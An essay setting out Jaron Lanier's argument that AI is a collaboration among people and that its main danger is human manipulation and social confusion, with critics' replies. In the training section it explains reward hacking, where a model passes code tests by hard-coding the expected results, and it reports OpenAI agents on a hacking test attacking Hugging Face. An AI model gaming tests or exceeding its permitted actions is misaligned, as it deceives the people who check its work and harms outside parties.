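# Jaron Lanier's case that the danger of AI is human madness, not alien minds

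## Jaron Lanier and the dispute over what AI is

Jaron Lanier (born 1960) is an American computer scientist, writer and composer who helped invent virtual reality in the 1980s and has worked for Microsoft since 2006. He has long criticized the phrase "artificial intelligence". In his view, a chatbot is a collaboration among the people whose writing and pictures went into it, and the danger is that people will use the technology to manipulate one another until they lose touch with reality. Many AI researchers instead fear that developers will build systems that pursue aims nobody intended and that nobody can then stop. Lanier agrees that the technology could lead to human extinction, but he disagrees about how that would happen and therefore about what people should do now.

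### Lanier's work and his employer

Lanier came to the subject as an engineer. After a year at Atari's research laboratory, he ran VPL Research from 1984 to 1990, according to the *Brief Biography of Jaron Lanier* on his website. Microsoft, on its page *Jaron Lanier*, describes VPL as the first company to sell virtual-reality products. It credits his team with the first virtual worlds that several people could enter at once through head-mounted displays, and with early uses of the technology in surgical simulation and vehicle interior design. From 1999 to 2002 he was chief scientist of Eyematic Interfaces, whose successor Google bought for its work on face recognition, so he has helped build the kind of software he declines to call intelligent.

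His books moved from the machines to the businesses that run on them. *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) protested against a web culture that he thought valued the crowd above the individual author. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he argued that the firms with the biggest computers grow rich on people's data without paying for it, while the middle class loses its living. *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* dealt with the algorithms that choose what people see online. His complaint about unpaid data underlies the proposal he now calls "data dignity," in which AI companies would trace a system's output to the people whose data shaped it and credit them or, in some versions, pay them.

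Lanier's title at Microsoft is Prime Unifying Scientist in the Office of the Chief Technology Officer, which abbreviates to "Octopus", a joke about his interest in the minds of cephalopods. It is less clear how closely he is involved with the company's AI products. The World Science Festival's page *Jaron Lanier* says he helps lead Microsoft's development of AI systems, but Microsoft gives only his title and focuses on virtual reality and his writing.

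Either way, the post creates a conflict of interest. Microsoft sells chatbots and has invested heavily in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. When one of its scientists tells the public that there is no AI and that a machine takeover is a silly thing to fear, Microsoft might be glad to hear it. Florence Read, who interviewed Lanier for the British site UnHerd in May 2023, asked whether working at Microsoft made the calmer view easier to take. Lanier conceded that "one is always somewhat compromised". He said he and the company had reached an accord that gives him something like academic freedom, under which he says what he thinks but does not speak for Microsoft. Three years later he told Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who hosts the StarTalk podcast, that Microsoft even encourages him to criticise it on those terms; Pangambam S (2026) published the transcript as *StarTalk*. Magazines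 that carry his work also print the disclaimer that he does not speak for Microsoft, as Tablet does on its page *Jaron Lanier*.

This answers a worry about censorship better than a worry about conflict of interest, because a scientist who is free to say anything still draws a salary. The account of the accord is also Lanier's own. Two other facts are stronger evidence that his job does not explain his views. The versions of data dignity that include payment would have companies like Microsoft pay for material they now take for free. Lanier also held his opinion of AI about a decade before he joined the company. In his 1990s essay *Agents of Alienation*, he called the idea of intelligent software agents "both wrong and evil" and ridiculed products including Microsoft's assistant program, Bob.

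### How developers train a language model

Much of the dispute is about what is inside a chatbot, which depends on how developers make it. The core is a large language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, to predict and produce language. In *Will AI make us crazy?*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Stover (2023) describes companies scraping this text with more regard for quantity than quality, taking some from carefully edited news articles and Wikipedia entries but much from less trustworthy sources.

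In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers. Software feeds it a stretch of text with the continuation hidden, and the model uses those numbers to compute a probability for every word that might come next (strictly, for every fragment of a word). The software then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word the human author wrote. The penalty is about 2.3 if that probability was 0.1, about 0.7 if it was 0.5, and zero if it was 1. The software shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, then moves on to the next stretch of text. After an immense number of these steps, the model can continue almost any passage in a way that a person plausibly might have. At this stage it learns only from what people wrote,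 which is what Lanier means when he calls such models "giant mash-ups of human creations".

After this stage, a model continues text, which is different from answering a question helpfully. Developers therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning, to strengthen behaviour that scores highly. In the version that uses human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers to the same request. Developers train a second program to predict those rankings, then adjust the model to make answers with a high predicted rank more likely. Stover describes companies relying on this method to reduce "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots produce in a confident tone. The score can also come from an automatic test of whether code runs correctly, or from comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer.

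In the first stage, the model learns to match what people wrote. In the second, it learns to score well, and it may do so with methods that no one in the training text demonstrated. Lanier's term "mash-up" fairly describes the first stage, but his critics can question whether it also covers the second.

Reinforcement learning also gives the simplest illustration of alignment, which is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. A system is misaligned when what it in effect pursues differs from what those people intend. "In effect" leaves open whether the system wants or experiences anything. Suppose the people ranking answers have no time to check facts and tend to prefer the answer that sounds most confident. Training will then strengthen confidence whether or not the answers are true, even though the developers wanted accuracy. Or suppose a programmer scores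 code by a fixed set of tests, and the model gets full marks by producing code that contains the expected results and does none of the work. Nobody planned either outcome. The cases that worry researchers most have the same structure but involve a far more capable system, one whose behaviour serves an unintended aim and whose operators can no longer correct it.

### The spring of 2023

These worries reached a wide public over a few weeks in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful language model, on 14 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, was dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to make the pause public and verifiable by outsiders. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree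 quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check compliance. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it was not seeking a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. The signatories' reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the prospect of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

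Lanier gave his own warning in the Guardian on 23 March, about a week before newspapers reported the letter, so he was not replying to it. He told the paper that the idea of AI surpassing people was silly, because AI is made of human abilities, and that the danger was human insanity. On 20 April the *New Yorker* published his essay "There Is No A.I.", and in the UnHerd interview the next month he described its argument as pragmatic. People can picture the new programs as alien intelligences or as a form of social collaboration, and he thinks the second picture leaves them better able to act.

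Lanier told UnHerd that he had not signed the letter for the same reason: "it fundamentally still mystified the technology". He said its signatories treated AI as a new alien entity, and that once people think this way, they cannot know what regulation would be good or even how to define harm. He still took the danger seriously. He told Read, "I'm not anti-doomist", and thought we could "confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code".

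The objection fits the letter's wording fairly well, since the signatories wrote of "digital minds" as well as nonhuman ones, but it fits their requests less well. They named particular harms and asked for specific rules: liability for damage that AI causes, audits, oversight of large pools of computing power, and watermarks to help people tell synthetic material from real. A legislator could adopt all of these while believing that a language model is a mash-up. The signatories also asked for "provenance" systems, which would record where a piece of content came from. That request is close to Lanier's wish to trace output to its human sources, though the institute wanted to expose fakes and track leaked models, while he wants to credit contributors.

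In her question, Read named Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as signatories. Musk did sign. Kahn (2023), reporting for *Fortune* on 29 March, listed him among more than 1,100 signatories, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. (The institute's count is now 31,810.) Altman did not sign. His name and Bill Gates's appeared near the top of a version that journalists saw before publication, but Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them, according to *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. Altman's name reappeared after the letter went public, which may explain Read's mistake. Lanier does not correct her in the published transcript.

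Altman did sign a different text two weeks after the UnHerd interview. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reported on 30 May that he had joined a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet by Lanier's account, Altman had also liked the *New Yorker* essay and said that he mostly agreed with it. If that is right, at least one prominent person could accept most of Lanier's view and still treat extinction as a reason for urgent action, as Lanier does himself.

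### Thirty years of the same argument

Lanier had been making his case for 28 years by the time of the *New Yorker* essay. In "Agents of Alienation" (1995), he discussed programs that companies promised would learn a user's tastes and pick out his news, and complained that people make themselves stupid to make such programs look smart. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he used the name "cybernetic totalism" for a set of interlocking beliefs about computers that he thought could change human experience more than any earlier ideology or religion. Warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk prompted *The Myth of AI* (2014), where he proposed that the biggest threat from AI probably comes from its not existing, and pointed to the unpaid translators whose work makes automatic translation possible. He and the economist Glen Weyl published "AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology" in *Wired*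 in March 2020. The *New Yorker* essay followed in 2023, and his website lists several later pieces, including "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You" and an article in *Nature*, both from the spring of 2025. In May 2026 he was on at least three podcasts. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) reports that Lanier told Tyson a language model is like Wikipedia, a vast document by many people, except that the contributors had less choice and are harder to see.

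This long record shows that Lanier was not simply reacting to ChatGPT. But he formed his view when the programs in question could do very little, and he framed it so that better programs would not count against it. In the 1990s he was already arguing that agents do not exist, whatever the software can do, and he was exasperated by readers who thought he meant only that agents were not good enough yet. As advice on how to think about computers, "there is no AI" can therefore outlast almost any advance in the technology, but this also makes it hard to test. His forecast of the danger is easier to test because it concerns what people do to themselves and to one another. In *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane*, Landymore quotes the forecast from the Guardian interview, where Lanier said the danger is that "we'll use our technology to become mutually unintelligible or to become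 ...".

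## Lanier's case for seeing AI as a collaboration among people

When Lanier says there is no AI, he is proposing a way to describe machines that plainly exist. In Inner Cosmos' *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?* (2025), a podcast episode with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, he compares the choice to an Escher drawing in which a viewer can see either fish or the birds that fill the gaps between them. Seen one way, an AI system is a thing that does this or that. Seen the other way, it is the joint effort of everyone whose data went into it, and nothing is there except those people. Put in order, the argument he makes across his talks and interviews runs like this:

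1. Developers build large AI models out of work that people did.
2. "A new creature" and "a collaboration among those people" describe such a model equally well.
3. Since nothing about the machine settles which description to use, the choice is a practical one.
4. People who picture a collaboration have more ways to act than people who picture a creature.
5. So people should picture a collaboration.

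Lanier is most explicit in USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, a short essay that calls the two ways of thinking about AI "equivalent from a strict technical point of view". He is therefore advising people on how to think about AI, and he does not mean to belittle it. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026), he said that cooperation on this scale was "even more glorious than having a big alien angel". He was content with the tool itself and wanted to change the culture, economics and politics around it.

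### Human work as the raw material

In the Annenberg essay, Lanier explains how a generator makes a picture of a cat. Developers first train a very large network to recognize what is in an image, using text found near images on the internet. They then run it in reverse. Starting from random specks, the program makes a random change, uses the network to check whether the result looks more like a cat, and keeps the change if it does. Because the program can meet several such conditions at once, a user can request a cat with a parachute playing a mandolin, and the program has to fit the paws to the instrument. Lanier concludes that the model "simply finds hidden correspondences in what people did".

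This account simplifies how image generators work, and Lanier also applies it to language models, which learn differently, by predicting text. He leaves out reinforcement learning, which can strengthen behaviour that nobody demonstrated, so "built from human work" describes the training data better than the trained model.

Lanier's favourite example is machine translation. In his 2014 talk, he said researchers had spent three decades looking for a compact algorithm that could translate using two dictionaries, and had failed. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere instead collected a huge stock of real translations and matched new documents against it phrase by phrase. The results were rough but usable, and Lanier welcomed them. But companies offered such services through invented personalities like Siri and Cortana, as though each one worked alone, when the services relied on the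 work of millions of human translators.

Companies had to collect new examples of the translators' work every day because slang, news and cultural references keep changing. They did this without the translators' knowledge and without paying them. Lanier thought the software could not keep working without the translators, even as their pay fell. He therefore rejected the common comparison between workers who lose out to technology and the makers of buggy whips, whose product nobody needed once cars arrived.

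The daily part of this example is dated. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, point out that the most advanced language models cost so much to train that developers update them only at long intervals. If every translator stopped work tomorrow, an existing model would go on translating, though it would slowly get worse at handling new slang. The example still shows that the ability to translate came from people, but it is weaker evidence that today's systems need constant human help, which matters for the bargaining power of anyone who hopes to be paid.

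Eagleman raised a more basic difficulty. Suppose a chatbot writes a poem and names a John Smith as its main influence. A whole culture shaped John Smith, so why stop at him? Lanier accepted that people also combine what they take from others, and that no fact about the world determines where to stop. He answered that technology has to be for somebody. Engineers who cannot say whom a machine benefits cannot say what problem it solves, he argued, so they have to treat people as the sources. He admitted that this means they must "somewhat mystify and elevate humans". His argument therefore depends on a commitment to people from its first step. Readers who share that commitment will hardly notice it, but someone who regards people and models as two kinds of text-recombining machine has no reason to accept it.

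### Turing's judge and Pascal's wager

Two further arguments support the claim that the machine cannot settle the matter. One concerns the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Lanier told UnHerd that a computer can pass either because it has become cleverer or because the judge has become stupider. The result looks the same. He had accused users of software agents of becoming stupider in this way in 1995, and he now went further, saying that human stupidity and machine intelligence are logically indistinguishable.

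He is right about a single conversation with a single judge, because the test measures only the gap between the machine and the judge. But researchers have other ways to find out which of the two changed. They can test the judge separately, or set tasks that don't depend on anyone's impression, such as writing a program that must run. Eagleman's own example can be checked in this way. Some researchers credit language models with a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what another person believes, because the models solve puzzles such as what someone will expect to find in a wrongly labelled bag. Eagleman thinks the models are echoing the countless discussions of such puzzles in their training text. If so, they should do worse on puzzles unlike any in that text. Lanier agreed with Eagleman but did not propose a test. He observed that a critic could say the same of people, who also pick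 up their answers from others, and he fell back on the need to elevate people anyway.

Lanier's other argument, which he gave to UnHerd, is that nobody can be certain anyone else has inner experience, so believing in it is always an act of faith, though one can have practical reasons for placing that faith in one object over another. He compared his reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one might as well believe in God in case heaven and hell are real, though he rejects the wager itself. People who stop believing in the inner lives of others are more likely to harm them, and he thinks the same is true of people who rank machines alongside humans. He concludes that anyone who wants humanity to continue should believe in people and "demote" computers.

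In this wager, Lanier counts only the harm to people, though denying a machine's experiences would also do harm if it had any. He claims only that it is safer to assume machines lack experience, not that he has shown they do. The wager also has no bearing on what a machine will do, since software can cause damage whether or not it feels anything.

### A religion with a priesthood

If AI can be described either as a creature or as a collaboration among people, Lanier has to explain why so many engineers prefer the first description. In the 2014 talk, he attributed this preference to religion. He said that technically minded people reject the old superstitions and then recreate them in new words. They await a threshold, which some call the singularity, after which a superior being will run the world. People may try to influence this being, and they are supposed to hold it in awe.

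Lanier also used the comparison to make an economic argument. Rulers have told people to build pyramids in the service of a god when the benefit went to the priests who spoke for the god. Similarly, he argued, translators and others who supply data are told they are helping "the AI", while the money goes to whoever owns the biggest computers. Presenting AI as a creature helps the owners because the creature appears to have done the work itself. At Brown, he contrasted this with the scientific habit of citation, which records who contributed what. He thinks people need that habit to keep hold of reality at all.

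The example of the unpaid translators makes this a reasonable account of who gains from seeing AI as a creature. It doesn't show that this view is wrong, because people can profit from a true belief. A company might also profit from Lanier's view, since customers are less likely to fear a product they regard as a large collaborative document. Lanier admits that he is replacing one act of faith with another, but argues that faith in people has better consequences. His case therefore depends on whether describing the machine differently would change any consequences.

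### Does a new description make anything safer?

The equivalence was literal in one case from the start of AI research. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) quotes the memoir of Herbert Simon, who wrote a program with Allen Newell to prove theorems in logic. In January 1956 their computer had not yet arrived, so they wrote the program's parts on index cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one part when called on, and together they proved the theorems. The group could accurately be called either a collaboration among people or a machine.

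But the theorems came out the same under either name, which is a problem for Lanier. If "creature" and "collaboration" are equivalent in the strict technical sense, they refer to the same program, with the same numbers inside it. The program will give the same response to the same input whatever anyone calls it, so changing the description does not by itself remove any hazard.

In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport describes this as plain human negligence. He says OpenAI took a common type of program, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran a great many copies with poor containment. He likens it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one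 will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. Newport's wording has some value because it changes whom a reader blames and what rule the reader might ask for, but the attack on Hugging Face is the same if we describe it as agents pursuing goals.

Lanier used similar reasoning himself in 2014. He imagined a small, cheap assassination drone that anyone could make on a 3D printer. In one version teenagers or terrorists print swarms of them, and in the other a self-directed program takes over the printers. He argued that the difference doesn't matter, because the danger lies in the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and society has to control that part in either case. This argument supports controlling drones but doesn't justify ignoring what directs them, because police could end the first attack by arresting the people behind it, while a self-directed program might carry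 on after its makers were in custody. Lanier set that possibility aside because he thought no algorithm was yet good enough, which was a judgement about the software of 2014. His reasoning also implies that what people call the thing in charge of the drones matters little to the victims.

He does not always hold to the equivalence, either. He told UnHerd that when a chatbot behaves bizarrely towards a user, the explanation should be that it was parodying a soap opera or fan fiction. According to UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), a summary of his talk at Berkeley, explanations of a model's behaviour would centre on how much particular inputs influenced it. These are claims that the collaboration picture explains the machine better than its rival does. If they are true, engineers should adopt that picture because it makes better predictions. They should use a different one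 for any behaviour that is easier to predict from what was rewarded in training than from the text the model was trained on. Either way, the choice would depend on evidence about the machine and would no longer be purely practical.

Lanier answers the charge that he is only renaming things by arguing that names change what people do. In his view, people who think of AI as a collaboration can check whose work went into it, rather than trying to persuade a creature to be good and facing the problem in old stories about genies, who twist whatever one asks. In the Annenberg essay he suggests that developers choose training data more carefully and find ways to switch off the influence of malicious or incompetent sources. He gave Eagleman the example of a user who disguises a request for bomb-making instructions as a request for a cake recipe. The wording may fool a filter, but if the system listed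 the documents that most influenced its answer, one about bombs would be among them. *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, Foresight Institute's notes to a podcast he recorded in 2026, also mentions a safety method he bases on multi-factor authentication, which asks a user for several separate proofs of identity.

He also draws a comparison with the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, which killed hundreds of people. He told UnHerd that the software that corrected the plane's flight path was probably useful in general, and that the disaster came from how Boeing sold it, documented it and trained pilots to use it. He expects similar disasters if companies tell customers that a chatbot is a companion they can trust or date.

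This reply partly meets the objection, because a description can change the machine if it leads engineers to clean up the training data. But the argument now rests on a claim about human behaviour, that picturing a creature "has a way of paralysing us", and Lanier supports it with analogies and no studies. The 2023 pause letter is some evidence against the claim, since its signatories pictured nonhuman minds and still asked for specific rules. Someone who believes a model is an alien intelligence can also filter its training data, and might be more anxious to do so. Lanier's more technical suggestions depend on whether anyone can trace an answer to its sources, which is an engineering question however people picture AI.

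Florence Read raised the doubt more bluntly in an interview for UnHerd, asking Lanier whether this was just self-comforting rhetoric. He said it was "not comforting at all". He argued that the mystical version lets people avoid responsibility, because they can sit and express awe at their own inventions, whereas his version demands far more work from engineers and regulators. That is a fair answer about the work involved, but his other statements are more soothing. In the Annenberg essay he promises that AI "becomes less scary" once people think of it as collaboration, and later in the UnHerd interview he said that the Terminator outcomes become "vanishingly unlikely" as long as people treat the technology as a human project. A change of description alone could not make those outcomes so unlikely, and nothing in his argument from equivalence supports the claim.

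### The researchers nearest to him

Several academics have reached similar conclusions with firmer arguments. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans published *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* in *Science* in 2025. They group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as means by which people use information that others have gathered. A market price compresses many facts about supply and demand into one number that buyers can use without knowing those facts. A language model compresses written culture in a comparable way, and also loses detail. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

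Lanier could have written that last example, but the four authors call the debate about models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived", rather than treating their own description as one of two equally good ones. Shalizi is blunter on his own site, where he denies that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, or even goals of the sort a thermostat has. He thinks worrying that they will turn into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. Shalizi is making a factual claim, so he would have to explain any finding that a model reliably steered towards some result as circumstances changed. Lanier could accept such a finding and still recommend his description as the healthier one.

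Farrell and colleagues also limit their claim in a way Lanier rarely does. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day learn about the world and set its own goals as people do, though in early 2025 they judged all such systems to be very far from it. Their argument covers the large models themselves, but developers now routinely build those models into agents that carry out tasks, which Newport calls a "relatively common technology". A card catalogue is much less obviously the right comparison for a program that acts.

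They share Lanier's worry that the owners of the models will profit at the expense of the people who produce the information, but they propose different remedies. Lanier wants to credit individual contributors, while they look to institutions like those that limited the harms of earlier technologies, such as editors and libel law for print or deposit insurance for banking. They don't find the view reassuring, since print and markets helped to overturn whole societies.

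In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which "normal" is a broad category that includes electricity and the internet. They sound like Lanier when they object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Their practical argument also has the same form as his. According to their outline, which Stephens reproduces in *AI as Normal Technology*, seeing AI as normal leads to very different ways of reducing risks, including misalignment, than seeing it as humanlike does.

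Unlike Lanier, they argue from the history of how inventions spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the paper, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, making products and getting them adopted, and stresses the big gap between a model and a useful product. This argument could be proved wrong if companies and governments handed important work to AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies. It also doesn't depend on Lanier's starting point, since it applies to electricity, which is not made out of anyone's writing. Farrell and colleagues, who do care about that starting point, say that the effects of large models will be markedly different from those of electricity, so even these allies disagree about which precedent to use.

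Narayanan and Kapoor have faced the same charge that Read made against Lanier. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people's wish that it were true, a wish the post's author shares. This objection has the same weakness as Lanier's comparison with religion, because it explains why people might hold a belief but doesn't show whether the belief is correct.

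The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. By her account, he needed a term that would cover some very different problems, appeal to a funder and set his group apart from the rival field of cybernetics. It now covers programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and generate text. She writes that grouping them together creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly.

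Lanier also finds the term slippery, and in 2014 he complained that it mixes useful techniques with a myth about a new creature. But he still treats AI as one subject, which he wants people to see differently, and Bender denies that it is one. Her list exposes a limit of his thesis, because a chess program can work from the rules of the game without being a collaboration among writers. The Annenberg essay accordingly covers only "GPT-style AI", and her objection is somewhat weaker for those systems. She calls the systems on her list separate and purpose-built, but a single chatbot can now translate a letter, write a program and discuss proteins. Lanier can explain that breadth by saying that translators, programmers and biologists all wrote things that went into the chatbot.

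## Lanier's case that the danger is manipulation and insanity

Lanier argues that AI could end humanity if people use it to provoke and mislead one another until they no longer have the mutual understanding and self-interest they need to survive. This could happen without a machine turning on its makers. In the Guardian interview that Landymore reports, he feared that "we die through insanity, essentially".

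Lanier uses "insanity" to describe a society as a whole, which could be insane in his sense even if most of its people were well by a doctor's standards. Two neighbours who see entirely different news may each reason sensibly from what they have seen, yet be unable to agree on whether an epidemic has started. If enough people then ignore a true warning, they harm themselves.

Lanier accepts that manipulation and insanity could lead to extinction. His website lists a Guardian interview headlined "'Extinction is on the table'" from 27 November 2022, three days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But he disputes that the danger comes from AI surpassing people. He told the paper in 2023 that this worry is like worrying that a car can outrun a human runner, when nobody concludes that the car has become a better runner. A pedestrian still has reason to fear a fast car whatever anyone calls it, so the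 comparison does little to rule out danger from AI that surpasses people.

### How a free service changes its users

Lanier worked out the mechanism from social media, years before chatbots were popular. In *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now*, he called the business BUMMER, short for "Behaviors of Users Modified, and Made into an Empire for Rent", according to America Magazine's review of the book.

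A social network is free to use and earns its money from advertisers and others who want to influence its users. It therefore has to hold people's attention and be able to change what they do. Its software records which posts each user clicks on and shows more of the same kind. According to the review, social media arouses negative emotions more easily and reliably than pleasant ones, so the software ends up favouring posts that make people angry or afraid. Nobody at the company has to intend this, because engineers who aim only for clicks will get anger as a by-product. For this reason, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who fears misalignment, uses social media as an example of it.

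Lanier told UnHerd that the result is that people are a little more vain, paranoid and irritable than before. He thinks this increase has been enough to change politics and damage mental health, especially in poor parts of the world. He also called the algorithms "dumbass-simple". If he is right that such crude programs did this harm, his forecast does not depend on AI becoming any cleverer.

He also believes that feeds make people more alike. His examples in the Guardian were Elon Musk, Kanye West and Donald Trump, who he thought had once had distinct personalities but had all turned into the same attention-seeking child in a schoolyard. This seems to conflict with his fear that people will become unintelligible to each other. Both could be true, because people may grow alike in temper while disagreeing about every fact, and vain, suspicious people have little patience for working out what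 somebody else means. But three celebrities are poor evidence about everyone else, because famous people had reasons to seek attention long before feeds existed. Stover notes that many already blame social media and screen time for anxiety, depression and suicide among young Americans, but it is hard to establish that they are the cause.

### Measuring taste and changing it

In his 2014 talk, Lanier gave a more technical reason to distrust these systems. A recommender suggests films, books or romantic partners based on what earlier users chose. Most of those users have been getting suggestions for years, so their choices partly reflect earlier suggestions as well as their own taste, and the system is learning from its own effects. Lanier said a legitimate recommender would need an "observatory" from which to watch people its suggestions had not influenced. Without one, he argued, it only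 "measures which manipulations work".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 510 of 1,000 people pick product A and 490 pick product B. Because A is ahead, the system recommends A to everyone. In each round, 10 percent of B's remaining users switch to A, and nobody switches back. After *n* rounds, B has 490 × 0.9ⁿ users.

| Rounds of recommendation | Users choosing A | Users choosing B |
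|---|---|---|
| 0 | 510 | 490 |
| 1 | 559 | 441 |
| 5 | 711 | 289 |
| 10 | 829 | 171 |

Users started out almost evenly divided between A and B, but after the tenth round the log shows 83 percent choosing A. An analyst who looks at the log then may well conclude that people strongly prefer A. If the system had recommended B from the start, with the same power to persuade, 822 of the same 1,000 people would have ended up choosing B. The final count is also consistent with 829 people having liked A all along and the recommendations having had no effect.

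The example leaves out factors that would soften the result. If 5 percent of A's users drifted back to B in each round, A's total would level off at about 667. Some of the people who switched might also have tried A and liked it better, in which case the system helped them. Lanier conceded that shopping and dating have always involved a bit of manipulation, and that this is not necessarily terrible. He objected that a whole economy was coming to depend on figures nobody could interpret.

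Lanier went too far, though, when he said nobody can know whether a recommender such as Amazon's is mostly measuring or mostly manipulating. A company can choose some users at random, stop sending them recommendations, and compare them with everyone else. In the example, a group without recommendations would stay at 51 percent for A while the others rose to 83, and the 32-point gap would measure the system's influence. Lanier does a rough version of this himself by erasing his history on a site or using several personas there. But if the company set up its comparison group only after the tenth round, 83 percent of that group would already choose A, and the test would miss everything the system had done until then. Lanier is right about this part, because few internet users now have tastes that no recommender has influenced.

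If nobody has an untouched population to compare with, Lanier himself cannot easily know how much vanity or paranoia the feeds have added either. Researchers could pay randomly chosen people to leave a social network and see whether they become calmer, but he cites no such experiment. He relies on his observations of public life and his experience working on recommendation algorithms, which he considers vastly overrated. This is a little surprising, since he also thinks they have changed politics. He may mean that the algorithms are good at getting people to accept their recommendations, even though they are bad at finding what people would like.

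Outsiders have even less information than the companies. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who co-founded a team at Twitter that studied the ethics of its algorithms, recalls that Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021 while they were studying political advertising, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. Researchers can still collect what a feed shows to public profiles. But only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation, so an outside auditor may have to ask users to donate their chats. It will therefore be harder to check chatbots for the pattern Lanier described than it was to check feeds.

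### What generative AI adds

In 2014 Lanier expected "mass incompetence, as opposed to Skynet", the computer network that attacks humanity in the Terminator films. He was talking about people choosing books and films badly. By 2023 he was talking about extinction. The main change was that programs could now produce the material as well as select it.

A generative program can write a new post for each reader, in whatever tone that reader responds to, at almost no cost, while a recommender can only pick from existing posts. Lanier told the Guardian that AI could make fake news faster, cheaper and on a larger scale, and that this combination is "where we might see our extinction". He told UnHerd that Russia had already used enormous numbers of fake accounts to divide Americans, though he doubted in 2023 that it had the computing resources for very large models. He worried somewhat more about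 China, and imagined someone there using TikTok data on the morning of an invasion of Taiwan.

The Taiwan scenario is the closest Lanier comes in that interview to describing how large numbers of people would die, and in it an ordinary war kills them. Propaganda does not kill a whole species, so confusion could cause extinction only by stopping people from dealing with something else that could kill everyone, such as nuclear weapons or an engineered disease. That is a serious risk, but its likelihood depends on those other dangers as well as on AI. One of them might be an AI system that nobody can control. A public that cannot agree on basic facts would be slow to shut such a system down, so the danger Lanier fears could make the one he dismisses more likely.

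Lanier told UnHerd that people can reach this level of stupidity only if they also "believe overly in the intelligence of the software". Anyone who thinks a program is wise will stop checking what it produces. His example in 2014 was Netflix, which then had few of the films a person might want to stream. In his view, its recommendations distracted people from the small catalogue, and because many of the available films were fine, customers credited the software with knowing their taste. He did not blame Netflix for this illusion, since its business is selling illusions, but he thought such experiences taught people to expect too much of algorithms in general. In 2025 he told The Creative Process, an interview podcast, that people who let algorithms guide them on social media become stupid in ways that suit the algorithms.

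This condition fits some of his dangers much better than others. It fits a person who follows a chatbot's medical advice without question, but not one who reads a fake news story and assumes that a journalist wrote it, because that reader has no opinion about machine intelligence. It also doesn't fit the feeds, which on Lanier's account made people paranoid and irritable even though hardly anyone thought of a feed as a mind. Persuading the public that there is no AI might therefore make people more careful with chatbots but leave them just as exposed to propaganda. Experiments on persuasion can test part of this by telling only some participants that a machine wrote what they are reading.

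### The Boeing comparison

Because Lanier thinks the software itself is simple, he looks for the harm in what companies do with it. He compares AI to the Boeing 737 Max, whose two crashes he blames on the "surrounding material" and not on the flight-correction software. He told UnHerd that how much Boeing told airlines about that software depended on how much they paid, and that pilots should always have been able to control it. He made a similar point about Spotify, saying that musicians were harmed by a business that promoted the platform at their expense, not by sending music over the internet.

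The comparison fits the way companies sell chatbots. A company can use the same language model in a program that checks contracts and in one that plays a devoted girlfriend. The second is riskier for a lonely user, and most of the extra risk comes from the company's decisions about what to promise, whom to advertise to and what warnings to give. A regulator can make rules about these decisions without deciding what a language model really is.

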